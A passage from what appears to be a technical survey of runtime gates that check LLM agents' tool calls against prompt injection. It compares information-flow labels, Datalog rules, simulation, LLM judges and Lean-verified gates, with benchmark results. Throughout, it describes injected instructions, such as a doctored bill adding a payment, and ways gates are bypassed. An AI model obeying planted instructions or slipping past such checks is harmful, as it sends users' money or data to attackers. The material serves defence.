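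FIDES, by Manuel Costa, Boris Köpf and colleagues (2025), gives data an integrity label, which records whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may see the content. Someone has to label the sources in advance, and the system then tracks the labels as the agent works. Once text from an untrusted source, such as a bill, enters the model's context, everything the model produces from that context counts as untrusted. Under the strict rule, the system refuses any consequential call from such a context. To soften this rule, the FIDES planner can hide a tool result from the model and reveal it only when needed.

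The strict rule is conservative. The label applies to the file regardless of its wording, so the gate blocks the electricity payment when the bill is doctored and, unfortunately, also when it is clean.

Palumbo and colleagues implemented the FIDES label policy in their own system and tested it on AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, with a prompt that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Without attacks, the agent completed 33.2% of its tasks with the policy added, compared with 83.7% with the prompt alone. The attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.6%. The test did not include the FIDES planner, so FIDES itself may well complete more tasks.

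### Rules over a graph of causes

FORGE, a gate by Palumbo and colleagues first circulated as PCAS, lets whoever writes the policy decide how much origin matters for each kind of action. It records every message, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph, and draws an edge from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before a call runs, FORGE turns the relevant part of the graph into facts and applies rules to them. The rules are written in Datalog, a language from database research whose programs consist of if-then rules.

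A policy for the banking agent could look like this, with `:-` meaning "if" and commas meaning "and":

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- Payment(a), Tainted(a), not Confirmed(a).
```

The middle rule refers to itself, so the taint spreads through any number of steps. If the agent summarises the bill and passes the summary to a second agent, a payment proposed by the second agent still counts as tainted. Palumbo and colleagues classify Progent and AgentSpec as unable to express such recursive rules or to reason about causes. Datalog always finishes with a single answer on a finite set of facts, which matters for a check that has to run before every action.

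The policy above blocks both payments in the doctored bill until the customer confirms them. It can't distinguish between them because FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on every message in the model's history. This assumption is the safer choice because, although extra edges can make a taint rule block too much, the gate can't detect an influence if its edge is missing.

To block less, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a finer policy for AgentDojo that looks at the individual action and its arguments. It asks whether the user requested the action's effect, and whether its destination comes from an acceptable source. On the same GPT-4o agent and with the same repeated prompt, this policy gave the following results:

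| Gate | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the FIDES label policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the finer policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The tool filter is a much simpler defence in which a model picks the permitted tools based on the user's request. With the finer policy, the agent completes about eleven percentage points fewer tasks than with the tool filter, but about two more attacks in every hundred are stopped. That trade is worthwhile for payments but probably not for restaurant bookings. If we count only attacks that had an actual effect, the finer policy's attack success rate falls to 0.2%, and the remaining attacks involve the agent's written reply, which FORGE did not check in this test.

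The rules take almost no time to evaluate. On τ²-bench, with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor. Agents that retry after a refusal add more time. On AgentDojo, the average run took 7.70 seconds with the finer policy and 5.93 seconds without it.

Datalog is also suited to rules about approvals. In a drug-safety system with five cooperating GPT-4.1 agents, the policy required each agent to have a supervisor's approval from its own session before querying a US drug-label database. Without the gate, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

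A person can write the rules directly, or a language model can translate them from prose, though nothing guarantees that the translation is right. Either way, the rules are fixed before the task starts, so FORGE, unlike Progent, does not adapt them to each request. Datalog also has no built-in notion of time, so a rule author can set a limit of three payments a day only by keeping the timestamps and counts by hand.

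FORGE's guarantee depends on complete mediation, meaning that every action is checked, and on an accurate record of what happened. Code that opens a raw network connection, for example, bypasses both the recording and the check.

### Trying the call out first

The gates described so far decide using only past events. SiLR, a gate by Zhou and colleagues, checks where an action leads, as a shield does, but uses a working simulator instead of a model of the environment. It runs each proposed call on a copy of the simulator and allows the real call only if the resulting state is acceptable.

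SiLR was tested on a power grid that already had overloaded lines. A rule that allows only actions that leave the grid safe could block every action here, since no single action may be enough to make the grid safe. SiLR instead allows an action if it overloads no new line and makes no existing overload noticeably worse, with a tolerance of about 5% per step. Checking only the total overload could miss a line that gets much worse. For example, if two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes this to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 even though one line's overload has almost doubled.

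The agent was Qwen3-14B, a small open model, which could make up to three proposals at each of eight steps. In three selected scenarios, SiLR brought the grid back to safety in all 21 episodes. A gate that required a fully repaired grid after every action never succeeded, and the best gate based on the total succeeded in 9 episodes. On the full set of 24 scenarios, the gap was smaller, at 120 of 120 episodes against 96. Each check took 17.5 to 30 milliseconds on one processor core.

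Zhou and colleagues prove that no sequence of allowed actions can overload a line that was not overloaded at the start, even if an attacker fully controls the model's prompts and observations. Their bound on how much existing overloads can worsen is looser, because a tolerance of 5% per step compounds to nearly 48% over eight steps. Both results assume that the simulator reproduces the real system exactly. The experiments met this assumption because they used a simulator in place of the real system.

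A bank could simulate the December payments on a copy of its ledger. The simulation would reveal an overdraft, but it would not distinguish a payment to the electricity company from a payment to the attacker, because both lower the balance and credit an account. A simulator shows what a call will do, but the gate needs another source of information to determine whether the customer wanted it.

Many environments have no simulator, so *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a model from records of earlier runs instead. The paper shares three of its four authors with AgentSpec, but it criticises rule-based monitors like AgentSpec for reacting only when a violation is imminent or has already happened. In its example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, and the food may be burning by the time the robot breaks that rule.

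ProbGuard describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It estimates the probability that one situation will follow another by counting how often that happened in recorded steps. For example, if 184 steps began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, and the stove went on in 31 of them, the estimated probability is 16.85%. These probabilities form a Markov chain, which ProbGuard uses to compute the probability that the run will stay safe. It intervenes when that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

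For household agents, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept about 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent at the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with prompting. In a driving simulation, warnings arrived up to 15.8 seconds before a violation at a threshold that raised no false alarms. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds for the household agents and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

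Predicting harm this way is useful when harm builds up gradually, but a payment gate can refuse at the last moment without any loss. ProbGuard also shares the weakness of probabilistic shields against an attacker, because a chain learned from genuine bills does not bound the risk from a doctored one.

### Asking another model

In another design, an LLM judge reads the proposed call together with the request and the rules, and decides whether the call fits them. Unlike the gates described so far, it can work directly from a rule written in ordinary language, such as "Only pay what the customer asked for".

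Google sells such a gate for business agents, which was in preview as of late November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a gateway intercepts the response of the agent's model and sends the proposed call to a policy engine, along with the conversation history and the organisation's rules. A language model in the engine then checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the engine replaces the call with a denial message, so the agent never receives a call to execute.

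The rules are written in ordinary English, and nobody translates them into a formal language. One of Google's examples is "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less." Compliance staff can write and edit such rules without changing the agent's code.

Pogorelec retells a Google example similar to the doctored bill. A finance team's agent reads a planning document containing hidden text with an instruction to delete the drafts in a folder. The judge blocks the deletion because the user did not ask for it. A good judge would block the extra payment in the December bill for the same reason. It would also allow the plumber's first bill, although nobody had saved the plumber's account. None of the hand-written payment rules above can block the extra payment and allow the plumber's bill without asking the customer. But if the attacker replaces the electricity company's account number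 instead of adding a line, the payment matches the user's request, so the judge no longer has that reason to block it.

The judge also has weaker evidence than a gate connected to the bank's records. It works from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the rules. Google advises developers to put any fact that a rule depends on into the agent's instructions, so a list of saved payees would have to go there. The conversation history normally includes the results of earlier tool calls, so the judge may also read the planted line. There is then no guarantee that the attacker's wording won't turn a refusal into an approval, so the gate does not meet the definition of conservative, however well it performs on average.

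Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google whom Pogorelec quotes, acknowledges that verdicts may vary because they come from a probabilistic model. She recommends running the engine for a trial period in which it only logs its verdicts, and using the judge alongside other controls.

The configuration determines whether the judge checks every call. The sample settings in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* are fail-closed, so the gateway refuses a request if it cannot reach the policy engine. But a model request gets no verdict if its address is missing from the gateway's list, and the engine does not support streamed responses. An administrator can also switch off the comparison with the user's request. In the guide's sample log, one refund check used 1,859 tokens, nearly all input. Neither the overview nor the guide gives an error rate.

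One variant uses less compute by calling the model only for questions that code cannot settle. *Think Before You Act* presents JevAct, in which a language model turns the written policy into code and a list of yes-or-no questions before deployment. The code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts. A separate 27-billion-parameter model answers the questions about the conversation with probabilities instead of text. For the bill, the code could compare the amount with a limit, and the model could estimate how likely it is that the customer asked for this payment.

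JevAct was built for reliability, and two of its choices would be dangerous in a security gate. First, an answer counts as "no" only if the model puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less, so uncertain answers count in the agent's favour. Second, after two rejected proposals, the next one runs without any check, so an agent that keeps following the planted instruction gets its payment through on the third attempt. In tests without an attacker on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where JevAct checks only calls that change something, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for four of six agents and fell for two.

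### What each design can express

The attack success rates reported for these gates come from different test set-ups, so they cannot be used to rank them. Even with no defense, attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time in tests by Shi and colleagues and 25.2% of the time in tests by Palumbo and colleagues. The kinds of rule each design can handle are easier to compare.

| Design | What it reads | Role of a language model | Can express | Cannot express |
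|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The proposed action and the conditions in its rules | None needed for a fixed rule | "Pay only saved accounts, up to £500" | Which inputs influenced the call |
| Progent | Tool name and arguments | Writes and updates the rules | "For this task, pay only this account, up to £120" | Where the account number came from |
| CaMeL | A plan made from the request, and the source of each value | Makes the plan | "Make one payment, and confirm any payee taken from a file" | Tasks whose steps emerge only from untrusted text |
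| FIDES | Trust and secrecy labels | None in the label check | "No payment after reading untrusted text" | Which of two payments from the same untrusted text is honest |
| FORGE | The graph of earlier events, identities and approvals | None, unless a rule calls a classifier | "No payment influenced by a stranger's file without approval in this session" | Time limits without manual bookkeeping; degrees of uncertainty |
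| SiLR | The simulated result of the call | None | "No action may overload a new line" | Whether the user wanted the result |
| ProbGuard | A few facts about the current state, and past runs | None | "Intervene if the run is likely to become unsafe" | A bound on what an attacker can do |
| LLM judge | The conversation, the rules and the proposed call | Makes the decision | "Pay only what the customer asked for" | A guarantee that the same rule always gives the same verdict |

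## What does a machine-checked proof establish about a gate?

A developer can know the right rule for a gate and still write code that breaks it, which is how an amount of NaN got past ScopeGate's payment ceiling. Testing catches some of these mistakes, but a payment gate can receive too many different calls to test them all, and an attacker needs only one untested call that the gate wrongly allows. A machine-checked proof that the code follows the rule covers every possible call.

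### From tests to theorems

Engineers write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Several recent gates use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (Lean, 2026), so the same file can hold the gate's code and the theorems about it. A small component called the kernel checks each finished proof, so it shouldn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it.

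In Lean, the core of the saved-payee gate could look like this:

```
def allows (saved : List String) (payee : String) (pence : Nat) : Bool :=
  saved.contains payee && decide (pence ≤ 50000)

theorem allows_sound : ∀ saved payee pence,
  allows saved payee pence = true → payee ∈ saved ∧ pence ≤ 50000
```

The definition is the code that runs. The theorem, shown here without its proof, is that whenever the gate allows a payment, the payee is on the list and the amount is at most £500. NaN can't get through, because the type `Nat` contains only whole numbers from zero upwards. But another program has to turn the agent's text into a `Nat`, and the theorem does not cover that program.

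For a gate this short, the theorem nearly repeats the code, so the proof adds little. Proofs are more useful when a rule depends on earlier events. The code then has to search through records, and the engineer can prove that its results always match a separate logical formula.

### Permits, requirements and forbids

LeanGuard, the gate in *LEANGUARD*, uses policies with three kinds of rule. A permit authorises a class of actions, and LeanGuard denies any action that no permit covers. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold, such as that the customer has confirmed this exact payment. A forbid blocks an action outright.

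Rules can refer to the past through three operators:

- PREVIOUS: the condition held at the preceding relevant event.
- ONCE: a matching event happened at some earlier point.
- SINCE: a condition has held continuously since some earlier event.

A policy author can restrict each operator to a time window, or to events that share a customer, a conversation or a resource. "The agent has read this order" then refers to the order in question rather than the last one the agent read.

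Suppose the banking agent may pay a new payee only if the customer confirmed the payee and has not withdrawn the confirmation since. The author would write this condition with SINCE. Once the customer confirms the plumber, the condition still holds after the agent reads a file, but it stops holding if the customer then withdraws the confirmation.

*LEANGUARD* specifies what these rules mean separately from the code that evaluates them, using LeanLTL, a Lean library for the temporal logic that shields also use. The operators in that logic run forward in time, so the specification lists the history from the newest event to the oldest. SINCE then becomes the standard operator "until". In the confirmation example, this means that as we go back from the present, we find no withdrawal until we reach the event where the customer gave the confirmation.

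The gate decides on a context *c*, which consists of the proposed call, the evidence from the authoritative records and the history. It allows the call exactly when

(∃ permit *p*: *p*(*c*)) ∧ (∀ requirement *r*: *r*(*c*)) ∧ (∀ forbid *f*: ¬*f*(*c*)) ∧ ErrorFree(*c*),

where the permits, requirements and forbids are those that apply to the call. In words, at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and nothing went wrong while the gate worked this out.

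### Missing data under a negation

Without the last condition, the gate could allow a payment because a database was down. Suppose the bank keeps a fraud record for each account, and a forbid blocks payments to any account whose record is marked "reported". The formula contains the negation of that forbid. If the lookup fails and the code treats a missing record as "not reported", the negation is true and the payment goes ahead.

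| Fraud record of the payee | If missing data counts as "false" | With the error-free condition |
|---|---|---|
| reported | refuse | refuse |
| not reported | allow | allow |
| missing | **allow** | refuse |

An attacker who can make the fraud-list lookup fail would not need to get the account off the list. LeanGuard blocks this attack by treating an error as different from "false" and refusing the call if any relevant part of the policy produces an error.

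This choice is not universal. Cedar, a widely used authorisation language from Amazon, also denies by default and lets a forbid override a permit, but it skips any policy whose evaluation ends in an error. It then decides "as if the erroring policy did not exist," according to a comment in its source code. If a permit covers the payment and the fraud rule is a forbid that hits an error, the payment goes through. A correctness proof would not reveal this problem, because it shows only that the code follows its specification, and the specification itself requires skipping the rule.

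Refusing on every error also means that software faults block calls. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, 72 of them because the connecting software mishandled the precision of prices.

### What the theorem covers

The main theorem in *LEANGUARD* is that, for every policy and context, if the gate returns "allow", the context satisfies the temporal-logic meaning of the formula. The underlying proof also establishes the converse, so the gate never refuses a call that satisfies the formula. Lean checks the proofs once, when the engineer builds the policy, so no proving happens while the agent runs.

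The theorem holds for every policy, including one that permits everything. It guarantees that the gate applies the rules correctly, whatever they are, so establishing useful protection also requires facts about the particular rules. For DTap, the second benchmark in the study, a further theorem about its rules shows that every call the gate admits names a tool with a reviewed description, has a valid grant for each of its effects and, where it needs approval, carries a previously unused confirmation.

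The theorem also does not show that the gate is conservative. It relates a single run to a formula, whereas conservativeness concerns two runs, one with the clean bill and one with the doctored bill. LeanGuard never counts text in a tool's output as evidence, so a doctored bill can turn a refusal of a given payment into an approval only by changing the records or the history that the gate reads. The surrounding software determines whether an attacker can do that, and the theorem assumes that this software reports the records faithfully and sends every consequential call through the gate.

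In LeanGuard, part of that software records each call before the tool starts, so an agent can't repeat a one-time refund while the first attempt is still in progress. If the outcome stays unknown, the refund remains unavailable. A confirmation is valid for one action with one set of arguments. The proof covers whether an unused confirmation record exists, but not the step that turns a customer's words into that record. In the τ²-bench experiments, a language model performed this step and sometimes got it wrong.

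### Enforcement results

*LEANGUARD* tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, under policies with 45 rules. Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With the gate, they executed none. The true number without the gate may be higher because missing consent could not be checked afterwards.

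The violation count is zero by construction, since the same policy both blocks the calls and counts the violations. It confirms that no refused call reached a tool, but it is not independent evidence that the rules are good. The effect on legitimate work is more informative. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% (p = 0.007) when the agent learned only that a call had been refused. When the agent also learned why, task success was 70.9%, which was not significantly different from 72.7%.

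Those tests had no attacker. DTap has indirect attacks, like the planted line in the bill, and direct ones, where the instruction arrives in the user's own message. Across seven kinds of application, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. The share of legitimate tasks completed in the same applications fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

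The reason is that the researchers gave the agent a read-only deployment. It had grants to read the customer's own records and public data, but no grants to change anything. The results differ sharply between applications:

| Application | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with gate | Direct attacks succeeding, without → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
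| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| All seven | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |

In travel and finance, the gate blocked every direct attack and every legitimate task. A rule that refuses all changes would achieve the same result without a proof. In medicine, the gate never let the agent register patients, which accounts for 992 of the 1,918 legitimate tasks that agents solved only without the gate.

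Telecom looks much better because its legitimate tasks rarely change anything, so the result doesn't show that the gate can tell a legitimate change from a malicious one. It is good evidence that the gate can protect an agent that only needs to read without disrupting its legitimate tasks. Testing whether the gate can distinguish between changes would require a deployment that allows some writes, and the attack figures would probably rise. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, the gate allowed no calls that changed anything, so the harm was in the agent's text.

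### Permissions that run out

The permissions discussed so far don't run out, but many real ones do. For example, an agent may be allowed to send one report or make three payments. *Agenra* presents a gate for such permissions, also with a core written and verified in Lean. The gate allows a call only if both the user's list of permissions and a separate list set by the application cover it. It searches each list in order and counts the call against the first matching permission that isn't used up. It does this before the tool runs, and the call still counts if the tool fails.

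This makes the effects of policy changes surprisingly hard to predict. In an example from *Agenra*, a task is allowed to delete objects A and B once each. The list has a permission to delete B once, followed by a permission to delete A once. An administrator then makes a seemingly harmless change, widening the first permission to cover either object.

| Deletions the agent proposes, in order | Original list | Widened list |
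|---|---|---|
| A, then B | both allowed | B refused |
| B, then A | both allowed | both allowed |
| A, then A again | second refused | **both allowed** |

With the widened list, deleting A uses up the first permission, because it is now the first match. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can delete A again but can no longer delete B. If these were payments, the electricity company could be paid twice and the plumber would go unpaid.

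The obvious checks miss the lost workflow. Every request that the old list allowed is still allowed at the start of a task, and a test that deletes B and then A succeeds. Comparing individual calls, as Progent does, would classify the change as an expansion and would not reveal that legitimate work will fail.

A cleverer rule for choosing which permission to use up does not solve the problem in general. Suppose an agent has one permission for "A or B" and another for "A or C", each good for one use. If the agent does A first, the gate has to use up one of them without knowing what comes next. If it uses up "A or B", it will block a later B, even though using up "A or C" would have allowed both actions. The other choice blocks a later C in the same way.

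Agenra instead checks each proposed revision before it takes effect. An untrusted program proposes a list of pairs, each matching a usage count under the old policy with one under the new. Lean then verifies that the starting counts are a listed pair and that, from any listed pair, the new policy can also charge every call that the old one can, with each such call leading to another listed pair. By induction, the new policy allows every sequence of calls, of any length, that the old one allowed. The widened list fails this check after one step because, once the agent has deleted A, the old policy can still charge a deletion of B but the new one can't.

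Some revisions, such as raising a quota or adding a permission at the end, are simple enough to certify from their structure alone. The study tested both methods on 51 revisions. A separately written program explored all possible sequences and found that 21 revisions preserved every workflow and 30 lost at least one. Agenra certified all 21 of the revisions that preserved every workflow, 16 by structure and five by pairing counts. It certified none of the other 30. The researchers wrote these revisions themselves, so the result doesn't show how many changes in real applications the method could certify.

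A certificate shows only that a policy change preserves legitimate work. In a report-delivery application, raising the send quota from one to two passes the check, but it also lets the agent send the report twice. An operator who wants at most one send has to check that separately, because the certificate doesn't limit new behaviour. The certificates also assume that calls run one at a time and that outside services return the same results under both policies.

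### Searching a finite model

Bounded model checking is an alternative to proof. The engineer describes the gate as a set of states and steps, limits its size, and has a program visit every reachable state. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes a common pairing of tools for this, the specification language TLA+ and its checker TLC. If TLC finds a violation, it returns the shortest sequence of steps that leads to it. This is much less work than a proof, and a counterexample is often easier to act on than a failed proof attempt.

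Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, used the model checker TLC to check a design for enforcing policies while a model generates its output, with drug doses for children as the main example. The specification of the design had five variables, three possible actions and at most five policy versions. TLC found 324 distinct states, and no forbidden action got permission in any of them.

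This answer is complete, but only for a very small system. Sharma's list of omissions includes several agents acting at once, realistic conflicts between policy updates and an unlimited number of policy versions. The three actions are only labels ("safe dosage", "unsafe dosage" and "escalate case"), so the search can't show whether a real prescription would get the right one.

Sharma appeals to the small-scope hypothesis, the idea that most design errors already appear in small models. This is a reasonable guide to accidental errors, but an attacker looks for the errors that small models miss. For example, a gate could limit an agent to 300 payments a day but store the count in a single byte, which returns to zero after 255. The count would never reach 300, so the limit would never apply. A search that stops after eight payments would miss this error. An inductive proof would have to show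 that a correct count stays correct after one more payment, and that step would fail at 255.

Several other studies of gates acknowledge this limit. *AID-Guard* (2026) describes its searches of 199 and 312 states as exhaustive only for the bounded models. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports no violations in a search of 340 states and adds that such counts are not evidence about unbounded programs. It also reports that the checks caught all thirteen versions of the model that were deliberately given one defect each. This is good practice because a search that finds no violations might be unable to detect them.

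The described design may also differ from the code that runs. *Agenra* avoids this because its search calls the same Lean functions as the deployed gate. The search still grows quickly with the number of events allowed. For the report application with six tools, it visited 66,575 nodes in under a second with a limit of six events, and 12.3 million nodes in two and a half minutes with a limit of eight. With a limit of four or five, the search found no violation, but it also found no way to deliver the report, so Agenra labels that result "vacuous".

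### What the proofs take for granted

Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a gate for agents that type commands into a computer, gives the clearest evidence of where verified gates fail. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does to files and the network, and translates this into a set of eleven abstract actions such as "read" and "copy". A Lean program checks these actions against the policy before the command's effects become real. A language model helped write proofs of seven properties of the test policy, for example that data marked secret never enters the agent's context. The proofs cover sequences of abstract actions of any length, but nobody has proved that the gate translates real commands into those actions correctly.

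Sistla and colleagues therefore tested the translation. They generated random chains of file operations, carried out each chain with randomly chosen commands, and checked whether the gate reached the same decision as it did for the intended actions. They also had a model attack the gate across ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they repaired gaps in the translation. It had missed some of the ways data can move between files, and no theorem about abstract actions could have caught those gaps.

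Verification thus moves a gate's weak points but does not remove them. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), which presents a gate that rechecks permission when an action takes effect, is unusually explicit about this. Of its 139 Lean theorems, 20 are counterexamples that show where a check or assumption fails. The paper also lists what the proofs do not cover, including the agent's intent, the cryptographic code and recovery after a crash.

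The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. On 28 July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a flaw that let malicious code make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. According to a report on the security site Openwall (2026), someone had used it to publish a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. An independent checker also accepted the proof, and Lean's standard report on the proof's assumptions showed nothing suspicious. LeanGuard's build script relies on that report to reject incomplete proofs, so it would not have caught the false proof. Later that year, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another flaw, which affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

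An engineer is unlikely to trigger such a flaw by accident. The risk is larger when the policy or its proofs come from an outside source, or from a language model that keeps trying until the checker accepts its output. The software that executes Lean programs can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a memory error in that software, found by feeding random inputs to a verified program.

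For LeanGuard and Agenra, the division between proof and trust is as follows:

| Part of the system | LeanGuard | Agenra |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on a given call, evidence and history | Proved to match the policy's temporal-logic meaning | Proved for selected checks, including charging, history and the origin of arguments |
| Changes to the policy | No theorem | Proved to preserve old workflows, if certified |
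| Adapters that supply the evidence | Trusted to report the records faithfully | Trusted to record where each value came from |
| Tool behaviour | Trusted to match the reviewed descriptions | Trusted to have only the declared effects |
| Serial execution | On DTap, a rule refuses a call while an earlier one is unresolved | Assumed by the proofs; a lock in the Python code enforces it |
| Translation layer | People review the Lean rules that a model drafted | Trusted Python code translates the policy and passes on calls |
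| Reviewers and approvals | Proved that an unused confirmation exists; its creation from dialogue is trusted | Proved that each approval works once, for one exact call; the reviewer's judgement is trusted |
| Complete mediation | Assumed | Assumed |
| Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime | Trusted | Trusted |

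## Do the enforced rules say what the written policy means?

The proofs in the previous section start from formal rules, which somebody has to derive from a written policy. Suppose a bank's handbook allows payments to new payees only after the customer has confirmed them, but the translation into rules omits the confirmation requirement. LeanGuard's theorem would still hold, even though the rules would allow a payment to an attacker that the customer never confirmed.

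### How much of a policy can become a rule

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each sentence of three agents' policies. They considered six mechanisms, including checks on a call's arguments, a required order of calls and a hard-coded confirmation step. They set aside sentences that only gave information or that the agent could not act on. Code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126 requirements, or 74%.

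| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline service (τ²-bench) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 (60%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93, and the other five needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking. The medical row deserves less weight because that benchmark has no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one.

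The requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups: tone and style, not making things up, following a set procedure, and common-sense judgement. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires judging what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce this rule, but it differs from the written policy. A customer who writes "I want my money back" gets nothing, and the agent can still offer compensation in text without calling the tools.

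The policies behind the 74% figure are also unusually precise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks for agents and found that 49 state no requirements, 19 give only goals such as refusing anything "unsafe", and only seven contain rules that someone could check.

### Four passes from document to gate

Even a precise policy needs translating, and developers increasingly give that job to a language model. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied what goes wrong when they do. NOMOS is a compiler that turns a policy document into rules for an action gate in four passes:

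1. PARSE splits the document into clauses.
2. EXTRACT has a language model propose rules for each clause, in the form "block these tools when this condition holds". The model must pick the condition from a fixed list, and it goes through the policy five times.
3. RESOLVE checks every proposal with ordinary code, then repairs or rejects the defective ones. A majority vote over the five runs removes unstable proposals.
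4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of all repairs and rejections.

Only EXTRACT uses a model, and the finished gate uses none. A person still has to prepare the list of conditions, the code that evaluates each one, and two tables, one listing the tools that can clear each condition and the other listing the arguments it reads. The list has 34 conditions for three customer-service domains.

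For example, the airline policy sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a rule that blocks the tool for updating a reservation's flights whenever the cabin is basic economy.

### Rules that could never work

The model never named a tool that didn't exist, but many of its proposed rules would have severely limited what the agent could do. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first, by looking up an email address or a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until the customer is authenticated, including the two lookup tools used for authentication, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

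RESOLVE can catch this without interpreting the policy. Let *T* be the set of tools that a rule guards and *E* the set of tools that can clear its condition. A tool in both sets would have to run before it is allowed to run, so RESOLVE removes it from *T*. The other checks are just as simple. In the table, *W* is the set of tools that change something, *R* the set of arguments a condition reads, and *P*ₜ the set of arguments that tool *t* accepts.

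| Defect | Example | What RESOLVE does | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | Authentication, as above | Replaces *T* with *T* \ *E* | 0 | 4 |
| Confirmation for read-only tools | Customer must approve a flight-status lookup | Replaces *T* with *T* ∩ *W* | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads arguments the tool lacks | Insurance condition on the flight-update tool | Drops *t* if *R* ∩ *P*ₜ is empty | 8 | 1 |
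| No tool can ever clear the condition | Authentication required where no tool authenticates | Rejects the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | Compensation rule that names no tool | Rejects the rule | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The 79 and 53 candidates pool five readings of the same policy, so these totals count a mistake five times if the model makes it in every reading. After merging duplicates and taking the vote, NOMOS kept ten airline rules and five retail rules.

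In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues drew a new set of proposals and compiled it with the checks switched off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function, whereas all of them could with the checks on.

A frontier model, though stronger, made some of the same mistakes when it compiled the airline policy. Six of its 91 candidate rules used an argument that the tool lacks. One finished rule required authentication, although the airline domain has no tool for authenticating. That rule guarded all 14 tools, so the gate would have refused every call if a check at loading time had not removed the rule.

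### When a fact is missing

NOMOS has two types of rule. A precondition blocks a call until its condition holds, and a prohibition blocks a call while its condition holds. When the gate has no information, a precondition such as "the customer must have confirmed the payment" blocks the payment, while a prohibition such as "the account must not have a fraud report" lets it through. For this reason the compiler prefers preconditions for confirmations and authorisations.

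An attacker can get past a prohibition by keeping a true fact out of the gate's evidence, but has to plant a false fact there to get past a precondition. Wherever the policy allows, a conservative gate should therefore use preconditions, which state what must be shown before an action. Where a prohibition is unavoidable, as with fraud reports, the gate needs a safeguard like LeanGuard's error-free condition.

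Whether missing evidence blocks a call depends on the value a rule's condition takes when the relevant fact is absent, not on the rule's label. NOMOS classifies the retail authentication rule as a prohibition with the condition "user not authenticated". That condition holds when there is no record of authentication, so missing evidence blocks the call. A designer has to check this for every condition.

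In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one prohibition was meant to block messages to unknown recipients by checking an argument called `recipient`. The model attached it to several tools that have no such argument, such as the one that posts to a channel. For those tools the condition was always false, so the rule never fired, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. Yu and colleagues then added a check that finds such rules and replaces their condition with a broader one, which blocks any target the user did not name, and no attacks succeeded after that.

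The repair cut the share of legitimate Slack tasks the agent completed from 57.1% with the dead rules in place to 14.3%. Without a gate, the agent completed 90.5%. Much of the work in an office chat involves acting on channels and links found in messages, and a rule based on who named the target can't distinguish the legitimate ones from an attacker's.

### Rules that work and are still wrong

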